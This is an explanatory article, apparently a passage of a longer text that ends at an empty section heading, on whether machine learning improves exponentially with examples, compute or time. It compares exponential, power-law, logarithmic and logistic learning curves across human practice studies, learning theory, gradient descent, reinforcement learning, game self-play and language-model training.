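# Does machine learning improve exponentially with practice, compute or time?

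## What it means to improve exponentially

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by hand. Image recognition, the strongest game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots all use it. People often describe its progress as exponential, which in conversation tends to mean "very fast". In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval, however long the interval. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, as when a town's population doubles every century. A single jump, such as a share price tripling overnight and then staying flat, doesn't meet the definition.

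Whether machine learning fits that definition depends on what is measured and what it is measured against. One could measure the share of photographs a program mislabels, the strength of a chess engine or the length of a programming job that a model can finish. Each can change with practice, computing power or time, and the shape of the change may differ in each case.

### Some vocabulary

A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines training as the process in which a model learns from data by repeatedly adjusting those weights. The adjustments are meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. For a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is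 the fraction of answers that are wrong.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers hold some examples back and measure the model's error on those, which is called the test error. Some of this error may remain even with unlimited data and computing power. For example, more practice will not help if a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a wolf from a husky. The part that would remain is called the irreducible error, and the rest is the reducible error.

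Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reach the same performance with less compute or less data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute. Effective compute combines the two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the raw computation that would give the same performance without any new algorithms. If a developer uses five times as much compute and a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises tenfold.

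### Five curves

Exponential growth follows the formula y = A·2^(t/T), where A is the starting value and T is the doubling time. Exponential decay follows y = A·2^(−t/H), where H is the half-life, the time it takes y to halve. A power law has the form y = A·x^(−a), where the exponent a sets how steeply y falls as x grows. Changing y by a fixed factor under a power law requires multiplying x by a fixed factor, rather than adding a fixed amount as in exponential growth or decay.

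With a logarithmic return, y = b + c·log x, multiplying the input x by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output y. The logistic curve, or S-curve, is y = K/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))), where K is the ceiling, k the early growth rate, m the midpoint and e about 2.718. It grows almost exponentially at first, passes an inflection point at half the ceiling and then levels off.

These shapes are easier to recognise on logarithmic axes, where equal ratios take up equal distances, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. The semi-log column below uses a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal one.

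| Curve | Ordinary axes | Semi-log axes | Log-log axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | rises ever more steeply | straight line upward | bends upward |
| Exponential decay | falls fast, then flattens | straight line downward | falls ever more steeply |
| Power law (falling) | falls fast, then flattens | falls fast, then flattens | straight line downward |
| Logarithmic return | rises ever more slowly | rises ever more slowly | rises ever more slowly |
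| Logistic curve | S-shape | straight at first, then level | bends upward, then levels |

Exponential decay and a power law look much alike on ordinary axes, which is one reason Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, advises plotting the same data on ordinary, semi-log and log-log axes. On a semi-log plot, a straight line means exponential change only if the vertical axis is the logarithmic one. If the horizontal axis is logarithmic, a straight line means logarithmic returns, the inverse of exponential growth. A reader who remembers only that the line was straight on a log plot may confuse the two.

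Formulas for real learning curves also need a term for error that never vanishes. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) review decades of attempts to fit formulas to test error, and they regard this term as almost necessary in any hard practical problem. The formulas then become y = c + A·2^(−n/H) and y = c + A·n^(−a), where n is the number of examples and c is the irreducible error. On the appropriate logarithmic axes, only the error above c falls in a straight line, while the total error levels off towards c. Viering and Loog also distrust logarithmic fits to any bounded score, because a logarithm rises without limit and eventually predicts an accuracy above 100%.

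### Two classifiers that keep halving their errors

Suppose two image classifiers have each been trained on 1,000 examples and have a test error of 40%, with no irreducible error. One improves exponentially, halving its error with every further 1,000 examples. The other follows a power law and halves its error whenever the number of examples grows tenfold, so its exponent a satisfies 10^(−a) = 1/2, which gives a ≈ 0.30.

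| Test error | Examples, exponential classifier | Extra examples for the next halving | Examples, power-law classifier | Extra examples for the next halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| 2.5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 90,000,000 |

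The left-hand column is the same for both classifiers, so on its own it would make them look like equally good learners. They differ in how many examples they need. The exponential classifier needs 1,000 examples for every halving of its error, while the power-law classifier needs ten times as many for each halving as for the one before. After 10,000 examples each, the exponential classifier's error is about 0.08%, while the power-law classifier's is still 20%.

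*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) explains the gap by writing each curve as a rule for how one more example changes the error. Under exponential decay, each new example removes a constant share of the remaining error, while under a power law that share shrinks as the error shrinks. For the power-law classifier here, each time the error halves, the share that one more example removes falls to a tenth of its previous value.

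### Shrinking error and growing ability

Even the exponential classifier does not improve exponentially in the sense most people have in mind, because its gains shrink. Its accuracy goes from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%, which are gains of 20, 10 and 5 points. If it also has an irreducible error of 4%, only the other 36 points of error halve, so the total error goes from 40% to 22%, 13% and 8.5% and never gets below 4%. Researchers who study learning have long called curves like this exponential. Novikov lists among the early examples a 1943 formula by the psychologist Clark Hull, in which habit strength depends exponentially on the number of reinforcements.

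The other meaning is that an ability grows by a constant factor, with no upper limit in the formula. If a model could finish one-hour jobs last year, two-hour jobs this year and four-hour jobs next year, each gain would be twice the last. A percentage score can't grow this way for long because it stops at 100, but the length of a job can. A claim of "exponential improvement" that doesn't name the quantity could therefore mean either that progress is running out or that it is accelerating.

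### Practice, compute and the calendar

The horizontal axis matters as much. Practice means giving one system more examples, training steps or games while its design stays the same. Viering and Loog point out that some researchers plot performance against the number of different examples and others against the number of passes over the same data, and that both call the result a "learning curve". Compute is a broader input, because a developer can use it for a larger model as well as for longer training. A plot against calendar time compares different systems, since people built the best model of 2026 with other methods, other data and a far larger budget than the best model of 2016.

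Novikov insists that calling a learning curve "exponential" or "power-law" is meaningless unless you name the input. For example, the power-law classifier's error follows a power law in the number of examples, halving with each tenfold increase. If its owner collects ten times as many examples every year, the error halves every year, so it decays exponentially in calendar time.

Much of the everyday dispute arises because people have different inputs in mind. Lagerkvist's *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* (2023), a short, self-described rant, objects to the argument that general AI must be close because scientific progress is exponential and chatbots already do some things nearly as well as people. It argues that the gains of language models look "logarithmic rather than exponential", because a modest improvement takes a vast increase in training data. This is a fair point about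 data, but it doesn't refute a claim about progress per year, since the amount of data may itself be growing exponentially.

One of its supporting arguments, that a single new text would make a model significantly better if improvement were exponential, is wrong because exponential growth can be arbitrarily slow. A quantity that doubled with every billion added texts would grow exponentially, but one text would raise it by less than a billionth.

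Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the complaint more carefully. It discusses an OpenAI chart of the o1 model's accuracy on a contest for elite high-school mathematicians. The points lie near straight lines, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy multiplied the compute needed by about the same factor. The return is therefore logarithmic, and the compute needed grows exponentially with the score. The paper distinguishes this from a power law, where the compute needed grows as a power of 1/error. Power-law growth is slower in principle, though the power can be large. For the power-law classifier, the number of examples needed grows as 1/error to the power of about 3.3.

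A power law with a small exponent is easy to confuse with a logarithm because the two curves are similar over a short range. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in the input leaves 89.1% of the error, while the logarithmic curve with the same starting slope leaves 88.5%. Forethought accepts both sides of the dispute, concluding that progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of resource.

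### Why a few points do not settle the shape

Suppose someone tests the power-law classifier only between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, where its error falls from 40% to 32.5%. An exponential decay can pass through the same two endpoints. At 1,500 examples, the exponential gives an error of 36.0% and the power law gives 35.4%. A test set of 1,000 pictures can't distinguish them, because chance alone typically shifts a measured error of that size by about 1.5 points. But with 10,000 examples, the exponential predicts an error of 6% and the power law 20%. With 100,000, the exponential predicts practically no error and the power law 10%. An unknown floor on the error makes the two curves even harder to tell apart, since it gives each formula one more number to adjust.

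*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that a roughly straight line on log-log axes is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. Sornette, also writing about probability distributions, cites a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over at least two to three factors of ten on *both* axes. Learning curves seldom cover that range. To cut its error a hundredfold, the power-law classifier would need about 4.4 million times as many examples, or 4.4 billion pictures.

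Growth curves have the same weakness at their upper end. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, then falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. Nobody knows the ceiling in advance, and ordinary measurement noise hides a 5% shortfall. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) illustrates the problem with 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The testing organisation METR had estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, and had fitted an exponential with a doubling time of seven months. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same points, with its inflection in June 2025. They still considered continued exponential growth plausible, and wrote that the data alone could not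 rule out either curve.

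## How error falls with more examples and more training steps

Psychologists were arguing about exponentials and power laws long before modern neural networks. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom argued that one formula, the power law of practice, covers the full range of human tasks. The time a person takes is T = B·N^(−a), where N is the number of times the person has done the task and B and a are constants. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) illustrates the law with an experiment by Seibel, in which people saw some of ten lights come on, in one of 1,023 possible patterns, and pressed the matching buttons. Their response times followed a power law for more than 75,000 trials.

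Newell and Rosenbloom compared a power law with an exponential on 15 data sets, and the power law fitted better every time. However, the pair had averaged each data set over its participants before fitting, as Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) explain in *Refining the Law of Practice*. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted each person separately in 17 data sets, and the exponential did better in most cases.

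When learners all improve exponentially, their average error can still follow a power law. Murre and Chessa (2011) proved this in *Power laws of learning and forgetting* for learners whose speeds follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities. In the simplest case, the average error after t units of practice is 1/(1 + t). It falls to 50% after one unit, 25% after three and 12.5% after seven, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before, even though each learner's error has a fixed half-life. The fast learners soon make few errors, so the later gains come from the slow ones. In simulated experiments with 20 rounds of practice, a power law fit the average better than an exponential once it covered more than a few learners. One person's average error on a vocabulary list can also follow a power law if some words are easier than others.

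Later work has mostly favoured the exponential for individuals. Evans and colleagues reanalysed the same 17 experiments with a method that pools people without averaging their curves. An exponential with a slow start described learning best in a clear majority of tasks. *Assessing the functions underlying learning using by-trial and by-participant models* reports similar results from two visual perception experiments, with no support for power laws.

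### A learner that only remembers

The vocabulary list matters for machines too, because a test error is an average over common and rare cases. Novikov builds a model of learning from this fact alone. Suppose a learner can meet K different situations, and situation k comes up with probability p_k on each trial. The learner masters a situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. After D trials, the chance that situation k has not yet come up is (1 − p_k)^D. Weighting each of these chances by how often the situation occurs, and adding them, gives the chance that the next situation will be a new one:

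x(D) = Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^D

This unmastered share is the learner's error. If all K situations are equally frequent, the error after D trials simplifies to (1 − 1/K)^D, which is almost exactly e^(−D/K), an exponential decay. With 100 equally frequent situations, about 37% remain unmastered after 100 trials and under 1% after 500. The error halves every 69 trials.

Some situations usually occur more often than others. In ordinary English text, the most common word, "the", appears about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. When frequency falls as a power of rank like this, it follows a Zipf distribution. Novikov writes the distribution as p_k ∝ k^(−(1+β)), with β above zero, and shows that the unmastered share falls with the number of trials, D, as the power law D^(−β/(1+β)). With β = 0.5 the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error takes eight times as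 many trials.

| Trials | Unmastered, 100 equal situations | Unmastered, Zipf with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 6,400 | practically none | 5% |
| 51,200 | practically none | 2.5% |

The Zipf learner is ahead at first, because a few common situations make up many of its trials. It then falls far behind, taking more than 800,000 trials to get the unmastered share down to 1%, compared with 459 when all situations are equally common.

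The factor of eight comes from the length of the list. After D trials, the learner has probably met most situations that occur more than once in D trials, and few of the rarer ones. With eight times as many trials, it probably also meets most situations down to one-eighth that frequency. Because frequency falls as k^(−1.5), where k is a situation's rank, this takes the learner four times as far down the list. The total frequency of all situations beyond rank k falls as k^(−0.5), so going four times as far down halves the total frequency of the situations beyond that point.

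Forgetting limits how far practice can raise the learning level. If the learner masters a new situation with probability w when it comes up, and forgets an old one with probability u, its learning level settles at w/(w + u), or 80% if w is 0.8 and u is 0.2.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same exponent for a machine-learning program that stores every labelled example in a table, repeats the stored label if the item comes up again, and errs on anything new. Hutter wanted to explain why the error of large neural networks falls so slowly with more data. For almost any model with a fixed number of adjustable weights, theory predicts that the error above the irreducible part eventually falls as n^(−1/2) or n^(−1), where n is the number of examples. The measured exponents for large networks are smaller than 1/2. Hutter's explanation is that the data always contain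 new things to learn.

The frequencies still have to fall slowly enough. If they fall exponentially down an endless list, Hutter's program has an error proportional to 1/n. Hutter also tested the first 20,469 words of a book from a standard collection of test files. More than half of the different words appeared only once. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well for a while, but over longer runs the error fell faster than the fitted line because the book's vocabulary is finite. Once only the rarest words remain to be learned, the error falls exponentially.

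When some labels are wrong, the program must average repeated examples instead of relying on one. Its squared error above the irreducible part then falls no faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples, even with a short list of equally likely situations. Hutter therefore treats the exponential curve as an artifact of perfect labels and right-or-wrong scoring.

### What a learner can guarantee

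Novikov and Hutter both assume a known list of frequencies. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) start instead from a set of candidate rules for sorting items into two classes. They assume that some rule in the set makes no errors, or arbitrarily few, and ask how fast the best possible learner's error must fall whatever the source of the examples. Apart from trivial sets of one or two rules, there are only three answers. The error falls exponentially with the number of examples n, it falls as 1/n (which they call a linear rate), or no rate holds for every source.

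An older theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, required a single guarantee that covers every source. Under that requirement, either the guaranteed error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, or no guarantee is possible, because the hardest source can change with n. Bousquet and colleagues hold the source fixed as examples accumulate, as happens in practice, and let the constants in the rate depend on the source.

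Error can always fall exponentially with the number of examples when the learner chooses from a finite set of rules. Suppose there are 1,000 rules, and each faulty rule errs on at least 5% of items. The chance that a given faulty rule fits all n random examples is at most 0.95^n, so the chance that any faulty rule fits them all is at most 1,000 × 0.95^n. That is 3.5% after 200 examples and 0.02% after 300.

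For an infinite set of candidate rules, whether exponential learning is possible depends on a game between the learner and an opponent. The opponent shows the learner one item at a time and then picks its label, but at least one candidate rule must still fit all the labels so far. Exponential learning is possible unless the opponent can build an endless tree of items, called an infinite Littlestone tree, in which both labels are always allowed.

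A threshold rule says "yes" to every number at or above some threshold t. If t must be a whole number, the tree ends along some branches, because only finitely many thresholds remain possible after the first "yes". The error can then fall exponentially. If t can be any real number, the tree can continue forever along every branch, because there is always another threshold between any two. After n random examples, the learner knows only that t lies in a gap between two of them, and that gap typically contains a share of the items proportional to 1/n.

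A harder game distinguishes sets of rules whose error falls as 1/n from those with no guaranteed rate. The opponent now shows one item in the first round, two in the second and three in the third, and every combination of labels must remain possible. If this can continue forever, the error still goes to zero for each source of data, but no rate is guaranteed. It can continue forever for the set of all possible rules on an endless list, which is the set Hutter's program learns from. The program's power law therefore depends on the data being Zipf-distributed, and its error could fall more slowly with another source. With 100 situations and two labels, there are only finitely many rules, so the error falls exponentially.

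These rates are for the best possible learner, but many practical methods use empirical risk minimisation, which picks a rule that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) found that, for any set of rules this method can learn, the guaranteed error falls at one of four rates: exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n or arbitrarily slow. With this method, the exponential rate requires a finite set of rules. The rate is arbitrarily slow when the rules can label arbitrarily large groups of items in every possible way.

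The whole-number thresholds show how the method can learn more slowly than necessary. Suppose the right answer is always "no". A method that only has to fit the data may place its threshold just above the largest number seen. It then mislabels every larger number, and these can make up about 1/n of the items. A better learner labels everything "no" until the data include a "yes".

Recent work has extended both results to data that no candidate rule fits perfectly, measuring how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found four optimal rates: exponential, slightly slower than exponential, faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow. For empirical risk minimisation, Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found the same rates except the slightly slower than exponential one. Error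 can therefore still fall exponentially with noisy labels if one counts only right and wrong answers. To answer correctly, a learner needs to know which label is more likely. The squared error in Hutter's noisy case also depends on estimating *how much* more likely it is, and that estimate improves more slowly.

All these theorems describe what happens eventually, and their constants can be so unfavourable that an exponential guarantee has no practical value. Novikov, citing Viering and Loog's review, reports that measured curves follow a power law in the overwhelming majority of problems.

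The exponents can be tiny when each item has many features. For predicting a smooth quantity from d features, the best guaranteed exponent is 2s/(2s + d), where s measures the smoothness. With s = 2 and four features, the exponent is 1/2 and halving the error takes four times the data. With 100 features, it is 1/26 and halving the error takes 67 million times the data. Deep networks avoid this, according to Novikov, because the functions they learn consist of simpler functions nested inside one another.

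### More steps on the same examples

A developer can also keep the examples fixed and train for longer. The error then falls because the computation is closer to complete, without any new information about the world. The usual procedure is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

The simplest example is a bowl-shaped loss with one weight, F = ½λw², where λ is the curvature. Its slope is λw, so a gradient descent step of size η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, each step removes 10% of the distance to the bottom. The loss is proportional to the square of that distance, so it falls by 19% per step and halves about every 3.3 steps.

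With many weights, the curvature differs between directions. A loss is strongly convex if the curvature is at least some positive number μ in every direction. If η is small enough for the most sharply curved direction, the excess loss after t steps is at most (1 − ημ)^t times its starting value. Each step removes at least a fraction ημ of the remaining excess loss, so the decay is exponential.

The half-life can be very long, however. In the same example, a direction with curvature 0.01 takes about 350 steps to halve its part of the loss, and one with curvature 0.0001 takes about 35,000. The loss in steep directions disappears early, leaving mostly the loss in shallow ones, just as slow learners account for most of the remaining error in Murre and Chessa's average. The total loss is a sum of exponentials with different half-lives, and Novikov shows that it becomes a power law if the curvatures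 follow a gamma distribution. If the curvatures instead fall as a power of rank, like word frequencies, and each direction contributes to the loss in proportion to its curvature, the loss falls as t^(−β/(1+β)), which is the Zipf formula with steps in place of trials. If the number of directions is finite, the loss eventually falls exponentially again, once almost all of it is in the shallowest direction.

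If the bowl has directions with no curvature, the guarantee weakens to 1/t for smooth losses and 1/√t for losses with kinks. Hutter notes that a neural network's loss is highly irregular and at best bowl-shaped near a solution, so the theory may be misleading for most of a training run.

Noise limits how far the loss can fall exponentially. Large models usually train by *stochastic* gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. If that estimate has variance σ², a constant step size η reduces the expected loss exponentially, but only to about ησ²/(2μ) above the minimum. This floor is 0.05 when μ and σ² are both 1 and the step size is 0.1. Halving the step size halves the floor but roughly doubles the half-life. Shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken, removes the floor, but the loss then approaches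 the minimum only as 1/t.

Hutter points out that some language models, such as GPT-3, have so much training text that they process almost every piece at most once. Each step then uses new examples, so the curves of error against steps and error against examples differ only in the scale of the horizontal axis. A fast exponential fall in error with steps is therefore most likely when a program trains repeatedly on the same data, and it is weak evidence of how well the program handles new cases.

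### Choosing the examples

The power laws above assume that examples arrive at random. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher and colleagues, 2022) proposed reducing error faster than these laws predict by discarding the less useful examples before training. Their theory predicted that error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, if the examples were ranked well enough. When they trained image classifiers on data pruned this way, error fell faster than a power law.

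In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. For the real-number threshold, it can choose the middle of the remaining gap each time, so each label halves the gap. Ten labels shrink the gap by a factor of 1,024, which would take about a thousand random examples. Active learning doesn't always reduce error exponentially, but Bousquet and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Hanneke that guarantees that error falls faster than 1/n, where n is the number of labels, for every set of rules that is learnable in PAC theory.

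Novikov's model gives the exact share of training each situation should get when its frequency in later use is known. For four situations with frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the best plan with only two training examples leaves out the two rarest, while the best plan with 20 gives all four nearly equal shares.

| Training examples | Unmastered, copying the frequencies in use | Unmastered, equal shares | Unmastered, best mix |
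|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.5% | 56.2% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 23.7% | 15.8% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Giving each of the K items an equal share of the D training trials lowers the error and makes it fall exponentially, as (1 − 1/K)^D, however unevenly the items occur in use. When K is large, the error halves about every 0.69K trials, so this helps little if K is in the billions.

A developer can't divide examples equally among the situations on an endless list. At best, the developer could present each situation once, starting with the most common. The unmastered share would then fall as D^(−β) instead of D^(−β/(1+β)). This is still a power law, but with β = 0.5, halving the error would take four times as many examples instead of eight times as many. The developer would also have to find the rare situations, which may require searching through as much raw data as before.

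Novikov's advice to leave out rare situations when training is short contradicts the common practice of including at least a few examples of every class. The advice depends on the learner never forgetting. If the learner does forget, rare situations need regular repetition, and leaving them out is no longer the best plan.

### One curve with several causes

The power law appears so widely that Rosenbloom and Newell took it as evidence for a single mechanism in the human mind, which they called chunking. With practice, a person learns to treat a familiar group of lights as one pattern instead of several. Their computer simulation of this process produced a power-law curve over 72,633 trials.

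Novikov thinks it is a mistake to infer how a learner works internally from the shape of its learning curve. A mixture of fast and slow learners, a long list of rare situations, and a spread of curvatures can each produce a power law, and the resulting curves are practically impossible to tell apart.

The warning also limits Novikov's own thesis, which is that the shape mainly reflects the environment. In another version of the model, all situations are equally frequent and the learner's chance of mastering a new one depends on how much it already knows. A constant chance gives an exponential, a chance that rises with how much the learner knows gives a logistic curve, and a chance that shrinks as a power of the remaining error gives a power law. Separating the explanations would require varying the frequencies while keeping the learner the same. Novikov notes that machine learning allows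 this kind of controlled experiment, while research on people mostly did not.

The model also leaves out generalisation, which is most of what makes machine learning useful. A situation is either mastered or not, and mastering one never helps or harms another. A trained classifier can recognise a husky in a new photograph, whereas Novikov's learner would need to have seen that exact photograph before. Hutter calls his own program, which has the same defect, "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". He suggests treating similar inputs as one situation, which works if the groups stay fixed. In a real network, the groups probably change as the data grow, which would also change the learning curve. Hutter doesn't know whether the formula linking the two exponents holds outside the toy model.

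## How play and trial and error improve performance

The learners described so far improve from examples that come with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent instead acts and then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but only when the game ends, so it needs many games to learn which moves helped. The data also change as the agent improves, because its actions determine which situations it encounters.

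### Updates and trials

Suppose a program keeps an estimate V of how often an opening move wins. After each game it applies the rule

V ← V + η(r − V)

where r is the reward and η, the step size, lies between 0 and 1. The estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards the latest result. On average, each update therefore leaves a share 1 − η of the gap between V and the true win rate, and t updates leave (1 − η)^t of it. With η = 0.1, the expected gap halves about every 6.6 games and falls to 1% of its starting size after 44. Novikov traces the rule back to formulas that psychologists used in the 1950s for rats in a maze.

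This exponential describes only the average over many imaginary runs. In any single run, a constant step size η leaves noise, as in stochastic gradient descent. If the move's true win rate is 50%, an estimate with η = 0.1 keeps swinging around that value, typically by about 11 points. Setting η to 1/n at the nth game shrinks the swings over time, because V is then the average of all results. The typical error is then 0.5/√n, or 5 points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. Reducing the typical error to ε takes a number of games proportional to 1/ε².

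The same split appears when an agent has to choose a series of actions. If it knows the rules of its environment, it can recalculate the value of every situation from the values of the situations that may follow. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most χ, the discount factor, which is the share of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of passes. An agent that must learn the rules by acting needs real trials, and in the guarantee Novikov cites, the number of trials grows as 1/ε² and as 1/(1 − χ)³. Raising χ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the agent look about ten times as far ahead, multiplies that bound by 1,000.

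### The Elo rating

A win rate depends on the opponent, so researchers usually measure playing strength with the Elo rating, which comes from chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. The odds of winning are 10^(d/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

A rating that rises in a straight line therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Take a program that starts level with its opponent and gains 100 points with every million games:

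| Games (millions) | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The odds double about every 1.2 million games throughout, but the expected score barely changes after the first few million. Ratings are also meaningful only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion will beat everyone the champion beats, which isn't true in rock-paper-scissors.

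### Self-play in Hex

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learns board games only by playing against itself, starting with random moves. A neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network trains on the resulting games. This training improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 such players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 at Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two edges of the board. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, played the snapshots against one another, and tested the best against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these sizes.

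Each player's rating followed a rough S-curve as compute increased. The best rating for a given amount of compute stayed near random play at first, then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. A gain of 500 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, so during that rise the odds grew roughly as compute to the power of 1.25, which is a power law rather than exponential growth. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same kind of power law in Connect Four and Pentago.

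In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noticed the same win rate in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Perhaps training in Hex amounts to collecting strategies in proportion to compute, though Jones acknowledged that the similarity might be a coincidence.

Performance in the game could not improve beyond perfect play, which took more compute to reach on larger boards. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed by about seven. At that rate, perfect play on a 9×9 board takes roughly 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board.

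In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) rated agents in single-player video games by running them all on the same 1,024 levels of a game and counting the higher score in each pairing as a win. In runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute raised an agent's rating by about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. This multiplies its odds of winning by about four, far less than in Hex.

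Their forecasts for 10^19 FLOP were about 80 points too high in both games. Going from 10^18 to 10^19 added about 200 points in Starpilot and only 100 in Craftax. Some of the shortfall may come from the choice of model size, since they tried only one size in the largest runs. But choosing the size the same way at 10^18 lowered scores by just 8 and 25 points, so the gains from more compute were probably starting to shrink.

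Ordinary game scores were much harder to forecast than Elo. Craftax agents first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and largely stopped fighting. For a while, a smaller model did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

### Language models and their ceilings

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge collection of text. Many then add reinforcement learning. For example, the model attempts a maths problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful chains of reasoning more likely.

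Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such training. They measured the share of attempts that solved 1,000 held-out problems, and fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half of the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their best method, the gains arrive like this:

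| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% |
| ½ | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 8 | 98% |

This is a logistic curve in the *logarithm* of compute, so it has no exponential phase in compute itself. Early gains follow a power law, growing roughly as C^B, and later the distance to the ceiling shrinks as another power law, C^(−B).

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and performance over the next 50,000 stayed close to the fitted curve. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, so the evidence for the slowdown is stronger than for the slow start.

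The ceiling on performance depended on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, while several other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast the model improved. A larger model overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so early results can be a poor guide to which method will eventually perform best.

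The early part of a training run can also be a poor guide to whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve, which levels off, and a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps of two training runs. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model that practised only maths stayed closer to the logarithmic curve, while the one that practised maths and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) uses a simplified model of a common training method to derive a curve that levels off. This curve fits the rewards of three language models well (R² of at least 0.91).

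Researchers disagree about why the gains run out. Training may mainly make a model use solutions it could already find, in which case progress must slow once those solutions are reliable. Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in maths. After training, their models solved more problems on the first attempt, but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

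Chess lets researchers study this more closely because they can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the reward training mostly reinforced correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the models had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

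The success rate of these chess models rose by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, then levelled off. That amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of the budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

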